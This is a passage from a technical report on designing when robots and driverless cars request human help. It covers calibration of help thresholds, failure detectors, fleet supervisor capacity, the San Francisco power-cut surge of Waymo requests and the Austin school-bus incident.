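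UPS ran on policies trained for particular tasks. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a general policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A VLA produces a stream of small actions, with no short list of options to choose from. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore used a single number, the predicted distance between the VLA's next action and an expert's. They trained a small network to predict this distance, and the robot asks when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

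To set the threshold, the designer runs complete tasks with each candidate value and counts the failures. A candidate passes if so few failures would be unlikely at the highest failure rate the user accepts. Suppose that rate is 20% and the designer has 50 test runs and wants 95% confidence. If there is only one candidate, it passes with five or fewer failures. With ten candidates, there is a greater chance that one passes by luck, so each must meet a stricter test, and the limit drops to two failures. The robot then uses the passing threshold that makes it ask least often.

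This method met the target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings and missed it by 1.1 percentage points in the other. One of the VLAs completed 62.8% of tasks without help and 72.0% with help. When it asked equally often but at random moments, it completed 65.5%, so the benefit came mostly from choosing the right moments. The threshold holds only for the version of the robot the designer tested. Liu and colleagues had to recalibrate it with fresh runs whenever the robot added an expert's corrections to its memory.

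The expert in these tests was another trained policy that answered immediately. The VLA sent requests at 49% of its decision points, and a human supervisor who took 40 seconds to answer each one could not keep up. In a warehouse, the supervisor would have to be able to take over for a whole stretch of movement.

### Failure detectors

A failure detector watches a policy while it runs and estimates whether the task is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for VLAs, which succeed on 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones. A small network takes the VLA's internal signals just before they become movements and turns them into a failure score. The network learns from successful and failed runs labelled only by how they ended, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

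The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that changes during the run. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs, so it guarantees only a limit on the rate of false alarms. With an allowed error of 10%, at most 10% of successful runs should set off an alarm, but the detector may miss any number of failures. If failures are rare, most alarms can still be false. In 1,000 lifts with 50 failures, a detector that caught every failure could also raise 95 false alarms, nearly two-thirds of all its alarms.

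In simulation, on tasks it wasn't trained on, the better version of the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best alternative reached 74%. Measures based on the VLA's own output probabilities reached only 54% to 62% on the two VLAs that provided them, so a designer shouldn't rely on those probabilities without checking them first.

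In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make this detector more reliable under changed conditions by adding runs with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. On a real robot arm, the average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one VLA and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. But always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the detector did worse than a constant alarm on the first VLA and only slightly better on the second. The scores are averaged over nine threshold settings, and a well-chosen one might do better.

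Designers also have to decide whether the threshold should change over time. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a changing threshold because scores vary during a normal run. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant one because a changing threshold doesn't suit tasks whose length varies a lot. A constant threshold probably suits the warehouse better, since a robot that waits for passing workers may take 20 seconds over one lift and two minutes over the next.

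An alarm also gives the supervisor little information about the cause. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), one version of a detector on a real robot identified the type of failure correctly 54% of the time on familiar tasks but only 22% on new ones, where guessing would give 20%. On an unfamiliar task, the robot should send the supervisor its images rather than a diagnosis.

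A detector that looks for failed tasks also does not flag forbidden ones. If the robot lifts the leaking box smoothly onto the tray, the detector registers a success.

### Learned help-seeking policies

The triggers above detect when a robot is in trouble, but the robot should ask only if the person can help. A learned help-seeking policy uses records of past requests to predict whether asking will improve the result.

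*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024), an early example from robot-assisted feeding, treats the decision to ask or act as a contextual bandit. This is a learning problem in which a program observes the current situation, picks an option and learns only how well that option turned out. The method builds on LinUCB, an algorithm that estimates each option's reward as a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bonus for options with uncertain estimates and picks the highest total. A bandit treats each decision separately, which is reasonable for one bite of food but less suitable for a robot in a tunnel, where a request now affects where the robot will be a minute later.

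Jiang and colleagues, at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used reinforcement learning to take those later effects into account. They trained the policy offline, using only records of 134 simulated runs in which a robot explored tunnels and people sometimes helped by placing waypoints. The policy's inputs are the robot's recent speed and movement, the area explored, the time since the last alert and a local map of obstacles.

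The network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with a person's help. These auxiliary predictions help the network learn which features of a situation matter, but they don't decide whether to ask. A separate part of the network estimates the long-term reward of asking and of carrying on. In the physical trial described below, the policy mostly asked when the predicted progress alone was low, and it asked more often if the predicted progress with help was high. A robot like this could learn to wait for the crouching worker and ask about the pallet.

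The reward scheme gives 1 point for a step with new progress and between 6 and 11 for an alert followed by a useful intervention. An alert loses a point if the intervention brings no progress, or if nobody responds and the robot recovers alone. The scheme has no penalty for interrupting the supervisor when the help succeeds, so a site with busy supervisors would need to add one.

With simulated expert helpers, the policy explored 232 m², compared with 224 m² for an adapted LinUCB and 199 m² for the fixed rules. A much simpler trigger used only the two predictions, asking for help when the robot's expected progress on its own was below 0.2 and expected helpfulness was above 0.2. It explored 219 m², achieving more than half of the policy's improvement over the fixed rules.

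### The trial with 20 supervisors

Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy with 20 people who supervised a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rules and one with the learned policy. They could place waypoints to help the robot. They had to check the labels on objects it had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time.

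| Measure (average per session) | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert | not applicable | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
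| Rated usefulness of alerts | not applicable | 5.21 | 5.29 |

The robot explored 14% more with the learned policy than with the fixed rules and sent 37% fewer alerts. Workload was significantly lower than in both other conditions. The differences in recovery time, trust and rated usefulness were not statistically significant, so people did better with the learned alerts without clearly noticing the improvement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rules may have seemed trustworthy because they reacted to things people could see, such as a robot that had stopped.

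A robot that makes progress after an alert might have freed itself without the person's help. To check this, researchers picked 40 robot states at random and replayed each in simulation, once with a simulated person's help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This is good evidence that help was useful on average, but it doesn't show that the policy's requests came when help was most useful.

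The trial has other limits. Most participants were novices, and they did one kind of task in one place. The simulated helpers used in development responded at once, whereas real supervisors may be slow or ignore an alert. The records were too sparse to compare types of failure. The physical trial compared the policy only with the fixed rules and with no alerts, so we don't know whether the simpler trigger based on two predictions would have done as well with real people.

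### Why asking more often may not help

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of deciding when a household robot should ask about a person's intentions or about the task. The robot helped simulated people over several days, using what it had learned about their routines. Robots that could ask generally did better than those that couldn't, but the number of questions did not reliably predict the results. The method that asked most often achieved high task accuracy, but a language model told to decide without examples also asked often and gained little from it. Two learned methods achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions.

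The simulated people always had time to answer, and He and colleagues treated every question as an equal burden. Liu and colleagues' results with random requests support the same conclusion, though. On one of their four groups of tasks, asking at random moments gave a slightly lower success rate than never asking (70.8% against 72.0%), even though an expert chose 43% of the actions. A designer who wants better results should therefore look first at when the robot asks, then at how often.

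### Choosing a trigger for the data available

A site with little data should start with fixed rules: the consent list, a limit on time without progress and a check for people in the way. For each request, the site should record what the robot measured, what the supervisor answered and what happened next. Someone should also review a random sample of moments when the robot didn't ask, because the record of requests leaves out the times it should have asked but didn't.

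The site can calibrate a cutoff once it has collected a few hundred labelled situations. Conformal prediction suits decisions with a short list of options, such as where to put a damaged box. If one decision leads to another, the designer should calibrate on whole tasks. A failure detector or a threshold tested on complete runs better suits a policy that produces continuous movement. The calibration data should include poor lighting, clutter and unusual packaging, and the site should recalibrate whenever it changes the policy, the cameras or the stock.

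A site with records of thousands of decisions, made with and without help, can train a policy for when to ask for help. The easiest first step is to predict whether the robot can recover alone and whether a person would help, then set a threshold for each. An engineer can inspect these two predictions when a request seems wrong. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra work only if it does clearly better on runs not used in training.

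A site can use several triggers at once, but their false alarms add up. Two detectors that each interrupt 10% of successful runs could together interrupt as many as 20%, so the designer should calibrate them together. The consent list should still apply no matter how much data the site collects.

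## Getting an answer in time, from one robot or from a fleet

Response time runs from when the robot sends a request until it has an answer it can use. The network has to carry the request to the supervisor and the answer back. In between, the request may sit in a queue until someone is free, and that person then has to take in the scene and decide. Finally, the robot has to check the answer against its surroundings and start moving. Designers should measure these delays separately because they need different remedies; a faster network, for example, doesn't shorten the wait for a free supervisor.

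### Where the seconds go

Network delay has drawn the most political attention. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compared seven developers of driverless vehicles and found average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 ms, with a worst case of 500 ms, and Nuro reported 200 ms. Motional reported 300 ms from the vehicle to the person and 80 ms in the other direction. Waymo reported medians of 150 ms for its agents in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure and said its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers.

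Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. Network delay matters less in remote assistance because the supervisor makes one decision per request instead of steering in continuous response to video. If the signal takes 250 ms each way and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to decide, the network accounts for about 2% of the response time.

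People are slower, and their response times vary far more. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the average time from request to advice, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds". In Jiang and colleagues' trial with the exploring robot, recovery after an alert took 11 to 14 seconds on average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, which took them from about 2 to about 26 seconds. Those drivers were already in the vehicle, and each had only one to look after.

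When answer times vary widely, designers should plan around a high percentile rather than the average. If answers take 8 seconds on average but one in twenty takes longer than 20, a robot that allows only 8 seconds will often have to stop. Designers should measure answer times at the site, on both busy and quiet days.

### Slowing down while waiting

Suppose the warehouse robot is 12 m from the entrance to a loading bay, which it may not enter without permission, and 95% of answers arrive within 20 seconds. At 1.0 m/s, with the reaction time and brakes used earlier, it needs 0.3 m to stop, so it must begin stopping after about 11.7 seconds. At about 0.59 m/s, it can keep moving for the full 20 seconds and still stop before the entrance.

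Slowing down delays the robot when the answer comes early. If the supervisor says yes after 8 seconds, the slowed robot speeds up again and reaches the line at about 15.3 seconds instead of 12. A third plan is to drive at full speed for 9.5 seconds and then crawl at 0.2 m/s. The table shows when the robot enters the bay under each plan, assuming that restarting from a full stop takes 2 seconds.

| Answer arrives after | Full speed, then stop at the line | 0.59 m/s throughout | Full speed, then crawl |
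|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 12.0 s | 15.3 s | 12.0 s |
| 15 s | 17.0 s | 18.1 s | 16.4 s |
| 20 s | 22.0 s | 20.2 s | 20.4 s |

Slowing down at once saves time only for the slowest answers. Crawling at the end is at least as fast in the first two rows and only 0.2 seconds slower in the third. Slowing early is still better if the approach is risky, for example when people are walking near the bay, or if a longer look might let the robot answer the question itself. When an answer takes more than 20 seconds, as one in twenty does, the robot ends up stopped at the line under every plan, so it needs a fallback state there.

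The robot could also ask sooner. If it sends the request 20.3 m from the line instead of 12 m, it can hold full speed for the whole 20 seconds. But some of these earlier requests will turn out to be unnecessary, because the bay empties or a closer view answers the robot's question.

Waymo appears to accept that trade. Its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, and according to its letter, the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers, though the company gave no percentage. If the claim is right, most requests take little of an agent's attention as long as the car withdraws them before the agent opens them. A request withdrawn after that has already taken some attention, and the cars may resolve fewer requests themselves during a surge.

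### Deadlines and silence

A request should carry a deadline, which is the last moment when a yes would still let the robot continue without stopping. For the robot approaching the bay at full speed, that is 11.7 seconds. The supervisor's screen can then list the most urgent requests first. If the deadline passes, the robot goes to its fallback state, and the request gets a new deadline based on how long that state remains safe.

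Under a consent rule, a robot can't treat silence as permission, so the designer has to decide what it does when no one answers. Aurora told the senator that a truck whose request goes unanswered "for whatever reason" would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional described a similar response to a lost connection. Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with their agents.

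A busy supervisor can delay an answer even when the connection works. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that cars unsure about a dark traffic signal wait until an agent deals with their request. If too many requests come in at once, a car could wait at a junction for a long time, and a rule that responds only to a lost connection wouldn't help it. The timer should start when the robot sends the request and run whether or not the connection is working.

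In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers such a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it instead pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not, he says it is arguably closer to level 3, where the system relies on a person to take over.

### When an answer is too old

An answer also needs an expiry time, because the supervisor judged the scene as it was in the picture. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s can cover 32 m in 20 seconds, so a 20-second-old picture is no evidence that the loading bay is clear, though it may still be good evidence of what is leaking from a box. An approval should therefore record which facts it depends on. Permission to lift the box can stand until the stain grows or someone moves the box, but the robot must check for people itself at the moment it acts.

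The companies describe checks of this kind. May Mobility blocks expired commands. In a Waymo example, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it, then went ahead once the road had cleared. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, says its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with what they sense. Checking guidance against sensor data catches a new obstacle but not a change in permission. If the site manager closes the loading bay ten seconds after the supervisor says yes, the floor looks the same, and only a withdrawal message or a short expiry time will stop the robot.

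### Separate thresholds for raising and lowering caution

While the robot waits for an answer, it keeps updating its estimate of the chance that people are in the bay, and this estimate tends to jitter. Suppose the robot slows down and sends a request whenever the estimate is above 10%. If the estimate goes 9%, 11%, 9%, 11%, the robot will brake and send a request, speed up and withdraw it, then brake again and send another.

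Control engineers avoid this with hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. The robot might raise its caution as soon as the estimate goes above 10% but lower it only after the estimate has stayed below 5% for two seconds. In the example, it slows down once and keeps one request open. A wider gap between the thresholds reduces false restarts but keeps the robot slow for longer after the danger has passed.

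### Keeping a fallback within reach

The robot at the loading bay has one safe place to wait, just before the line. A robot with several possible fallback states has to avoid driving past the best one while it waits to learn which to use. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a system in which a fast detector checks each observation for anything unusual. When the detector finds something, a much slower large language model reasons about whether the robot needs a fallback and which one. Meanwhile, a predictive controller chooses only movements that keep every candidate fallback reachable until the model's answer is due.

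The same method can cover a wait for a person. Suppose the robot can't turn round in the aisle, and the supervisor might tell it either to pull into a side bay 8 m ahead or to stop at the line 12 m ahead. To keep both options available for 20 seconds, the robot has to slow to about 0.40 m/s, compared with 0.59 m/s if stopping at the line were the only option. To reduce this slowdown, a designer can drop fallbacks that are rarely chosen, or have the robot ask before it gets close to the first one.

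Human response times are harder to plan for than a language model's, because people's slowest answers can take many times longer than the average. The controller needs a firm time limit, after which the robot picks a fallback on its own.

Later work does some of the slow reasoning before an emergency. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) use large models during normal operation to anticipate failures and identify safe places to go. When a monitor raises an alarm, a faster planner finds a route to one of them. A warehouse could similarly have its supervisors approve side bays and spill procedures before the shift, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

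### How many robots one person can supervise

All of this assumes that a supervisor is free to look at the request. In a fleet, that depends on how many other robots are asking. Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle their fan-out, a measure that Olsen and Wood examined in *Fan-out* (2004). A simple estimate uses two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it when it does:

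fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot asks once every 40 minutes and an answer takes 30 seconds, one supervisor could in theory handle 81 robots, but only if the requests arrived one after another with no gaps or overlaps. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting time to such estimates, including time spent in the queue and time lost before the person notices that a vehicle needs help. Both reduce the number of vehicles a person can usefully supervise.

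If 10 supervisors oversee 400 robots and each answer still takes 30 seconds, the supervisors can give 20 answers a minute. When each robot sends one request every 40 minutes, the fleet sends about 10 a minute, or half of what the supervisors can handle. If requests arrive at random and independently, fewer than 4% of them have to wait, by standard queueing formulas. The site's managers could reasonably conclude that they have twice the staff they need.

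Now suppose each running robot starts to need an answer every 5 minutes. With all 400 running, they would send 80 requests a minute, four times what the supervisors can answer. Waiting robots don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 100 robots are running and sending 20 requests a minute. The other 300 are stopped, and at 20 answers a minute, each waits about 15 minutes.

After only five minutes, about 190 robots would be standing still. If the cause disappeared once all 300 were waiting, the supervisors would still need about 20 minutes to clear the backlog. The fleet has less slack than "half the capacity" suggests, because doubling the normal request rate would use it all up.

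Long waits can make matters worse because answers go out of date. If a reply takes 15 minutes and the scene has changed in half the cases, those robots have to ask again. Half the supervisors' work is then wasted, and only about 50 robots keep running while 350 stand still. Smith, who has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests in the driverless-car industry, warns that they can create "spiraling delays" longer than understaffing alone would cause.

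### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car might also ask a remote agent to confirm that it was safe and appropriate to proceed. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, that it had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, when its fleet was smaller.

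Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. The sequence below combines Waymo's filing with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and text messages reported in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
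| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
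| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking and recalling its cars |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city peak |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

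Like the cars, city dispatchers had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, totalling 2 hours 36 minutes, and SFMTA believes they spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline should have let them bypass the backlog, but the same event overloaded it.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. This counts stops rather than cars, and includes some caused by ordinary traffic or other drivers. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reported at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. From phone calls and staff reports, SFMTA identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers its figures incomplete because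 staff were busy with the emergency. The number of harmful incidents probably lies between the city's total and Waymo's.

Waymo gave the spike in requests as the cause, but CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that the cars also lost contact when the mobile network failed, which isn't in Waymo's explanation to the regulator. Some cars may well have lost their connection, but the company described cars that waited for an agent and then drove on, which fits a slow queue. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

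Waymo also reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings must have gone smoothly, but that doesn't show the confirmation checks were unnecessary, because the total may include crossings that agents approved. Tesla (2026) pointed out to the regulator that its own cars had completed every ride. Those cars use a driver-assistance system with a person at the wheel, who could deal with a dark signal without asking anyone.

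Waymo called the event a novel challenge, and its size may have been new. But the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) had already listed traffic signal outages among the situations needing faster communication from driverless cars.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that it had also increased training for hotline staff and created a triage system. It declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

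### What Waymo's staffing figures can show

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If every car were on the road and each request took an agent 15 seconds, the agents could keep up as long as each car requested help no more than about once every 11 minutes. The companies keep their request rates secret, so outsiders can't tell how close Waymo normally runs to that limit.

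The ratio also overstates the help available for any one problem. Waymo assigns each request to an agent certified for that type of request, and some of the 70 belong to a team that deals with collisions and emergency services. If only 30 were certified for dark traffic signals, the other 40 could be idle while those requests piled up. Working from several sites protects the service when one site fails, but it doesn't add agents.

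### Requests with a shared cause

Staffing calculations usually assume that requests are independent. If the 400 warehouse robots send an average of 10 requests a minute at random, more than 20 will arrive in one minute only about once in ten hours, so a small margin of spare capacity is enough. But a power cut makes every robot in an area uncertain about the same thing at once, and the resulting surge in requests can't be predicted from the average rate on ordinary days.

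In the warehouse, the shared cause might be a failed lighting circuit, a new type of packaging or a software update that makes a detector too sensitive. If 200 robots ask within a few seconds, the last one waits ten minutes. The site would need 100 supervisors to answer them all within a minute. Planning for surges therefore starts with listing such causes and estimating how many robots each would affect, rather than with last month's request log.

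The stopped robots can then cause further requests. Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some Waymo cars were blocking others. In an aisle, one robot waiting for an answer could block five more, each of which would soon send its own request because it wasn't making progress. A system that handles each request separately might answer the five at the back first, although none of them can move.

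### Parking robots before they get stuck

The quickest remedy is to reduce the number of robots at work. In the surge above, 10 supervisors can support only about 110 robots, 100 running and 10 getting answers. The other 290 will stand idle whatever the site does, but the site can choose where. Sending them to side bays early keeps the aisles clear, because otherwise they stop wherever they are when they next need help.

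Zoox described a policy like this, in which it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer cars available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge and nearly six hours after the first traffic signals went dark. Suspending service earlier would have cost Waymo some fares on a busy Saturday but would probably have left fewer cars stopped at junctions.

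An alarm on the request rate lets a manager decide early. A warehouse alarm set at more than 20 requests in a minute would sound by chance about once in ten hours, and it would catch the surge to 80 in the first minute. The alarm should lead to a prepared action, such as sending every robot with an empty gripper to a bay, because a manager who has to work out a plan from scratch will lose the time gained by the early warning.

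### Answering the right requests first

Answering urgent requests first doesn't let supervisors handle more requests, but it shortens the wait for the robots whose delay would do the most harm. Suppose one request in twenty is urgent, such as one from a robot blocking a fire exit. If 10 supervisors each take 30 seconds per request, one becomes free about every 3 seconds, so an urgent request gets attention almost at once. The other requests wait about 16 minutes, up from 15 without priorities.

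The ranking should count the harm a stopped robot does to others, including the robots stuck behind it. This requires a view of the whole fleet, since a robot at the front of a blocked aisle may not detect the robots behind it. Emergency crews also need a separate phone line, with staff who don't handle routine requests. People trying to clear the way to a fire waited on hold on Waymo's hotline.

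Low-priority requests also need a limit on their wait, because a long surge could keep pushing them back. A robot whose turn isn't likely to come soon should go to its fallback state and withdraw the request. The loss calculation can include the expected wait, which raises the interruption cost. At 10 cents a second, a 15-minute wait costs $90, while an answer about the leaking box is worth at most $17.25. The robot should leave the box on the shelf and do other work, which also shortens the queue. A car in the middle of a junction doesn't have that choice and still needs an answer or a way out of the junction.

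### One answer for many robots

When requests share a cause, one answer may settle them all. In the warehouse surge, the new cause accounts for seven of every eight requests. If a supervisor can decide once how to handle it, the rate falls back to about 10 a minute, and the same 10 people can keep up. Waymo's blackout marking works in a similar way, by giving the cars information about the power cut so that they have fewer reasons to ask.

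When one answer covers the whole fleet, a wrong approval reaches every robot. Suppose 200 robots ask to do something they shouldn't, and a supervisor wrongly approves 10% of such requests. If the supervisor answers each robot separately, about 20 will go wrong. If one answer covers all 200, there is a 90% chance that none go wrong and a 10% chance that all do. The average is 20 either way, but 200 simultaneous mistakes are much harder to put right than 20.

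Answering 200 requests one by one takes 100 minutes of staff time, so the site can use some of the time it saves to make the shared decision carefully. Two people spending five minutes each would use only ten minutes. They should limit the decision to a place, a period and a set of conditions. An instruction such as "Treat dark signals in this district as four-way stops until 8 p.m." is still wrong at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, so each robot has to look for exceptions and ask about those. The site could also release a few robots first and watch what happens.

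### Reserve staff and fewer requests

Reserve staff are the most direct remedy and the most expensive. To keep the 400 robots running through the surge, the site would need at least 37 supervisors instead of 10. The 27 extra people would have to be trained, certified for the right kind of request and ready within minutes, because half the fleet has stopped after about five. Few sites could justify the expense for an event that happens once a year.

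A smaller reserve is still useful. Ten more supervisors would double the number of robots kept running to about 200 and shorten the recovery afterwards. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Several companies could perhaps share a reserve, although they would all need it at once in a citywide emergency.

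Over time, a fleet can ask for help less often. Motional reported that requests about unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. These percentages are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show how far the number of requests fell, but a drop that large suggests the cars now handle most such obstacles themselves.

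A site can also stop its robots from asking questions whose answer is nearly always yes. Before it does, someone should check whether the robots could have recognised the cases where the answer was no. Waymo's confirmation checks were a sensible precaution for a small fleet, but became a hazard when hundreds of cars depended on them during one power cut. A limit that suits 50 robots may fail at 400, so the site should repeat the surge calculation before any new robots start work.

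## Wording the request and checking the answer

A quick answer does harm if it is wrong and the robot acts on it. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, asked a remote agent about it, got a wrong answer and drove past the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account of the incident in March.

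### The Austin school bus

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus was picking up students at about 7:55 a.m. on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote agents the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

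The order of events is fairly certain because the bus carried cameras. The NTSB is still investigating every aspect of the case, including why the agent said no, and hasn't published what the agent's screen showed. CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB's account gives only the sequence of events. The full inquiry could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

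The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Neither seems to be the most likely explanation. The office's complaint about licences concerned Waymo's agents overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. A network delay of a fraction of a second would matter only if the picture was taken just before the signals came on.

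Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that in autumn 2025 the software sometimes judged that a stopped Waymo car was in the bus's way and drove it on. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin case. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the update (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Nobody outside Waymo and the two agencies can say how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer.

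### Why the car accepted the answer

Five weeks after the incident, Waymo wrote to the senator that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion and refuse unsafe paths, and that it checks this in every software release. Aurora wrote that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely, and Nuro wrote that its system overrides inputs that could create a risk. Markey's office reported that all seven companies had given this assurance. However, Tesla's letter describes limits on remote commands, such as a maximum speed, rather than a way to reject bad advice. The office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' claim.

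The letters' examples concern things a car can detect for itself, such as an object in its path. In Austin, the car asked the agent whether the law required it to stop for the bus, and the agent answered that question rather than suggesting a path. The law makes drivers wait because a child might step out a moment later. The lane past the bus may well have been clear at the time, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. If a car replaces its own estimate with the agent's answer, it has nothing left to check the answer against.

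### What a request has to contain

The agent's "no" could have meant at least three things: that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that no signals were visible in the picture. The car should have driven on in the first two cases and stayed put in the third. "No" also sounds like a refusal, but here it let the car go, so it counts as a wrong approval.

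A request should begin with the proposed action, such as driving past a bus, because an agent who reads only a question about signals may treat it as a labelling task. Motional's cars send "situational context and a proposed plan", and Zoox's staff can see what the car plans to do.

The request should next give the reason for doubt, such as "The camera detects red flashes but can't make out a stop arm," so the agent knows where to look. The evidence should be current and show how old it is. A few seconds of video are better than a still, because a flashing light is dark about half the time and a still has about an even chance of missing it.

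The request should also state what the robot will do after each answer. If the button reads "Signals off: drive past", an agent who can't see any signals is less likely to press it.

Finally, the human agent needs to be able to answer "I can't tell", and the robot should treat that answer as a reason to stay in its fallback state. Without that option, an unsure agent has to guess. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and agents will avoid this answer if managers count it as slow or unhelpful.

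### Yes or no, a choice, or an open question

The robot at the leaking box could put its question in several forms.

| Form | At the leaking box | When it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Lift this box onto the tray?" | There is one sensible action and little time | The supervisor agrees without looking |
| Choice | "Lift it, leave it or call the spill team?" | The robot knows the likely answers | The right answer isn't on the list |
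| Open question | "What should happen to this box?" | The robot has no good proposal | The answer is slow, or the robot misunderstands it |

A list of options suits most requests, because comparing options takes more thought than pressing yes. The list needs "none of these", for a supervisor who knows the answer but can't find it there, as well as "I can't tell". Motional's agents can quickly approve the car's plan or correct a bad one by suggesting another path.

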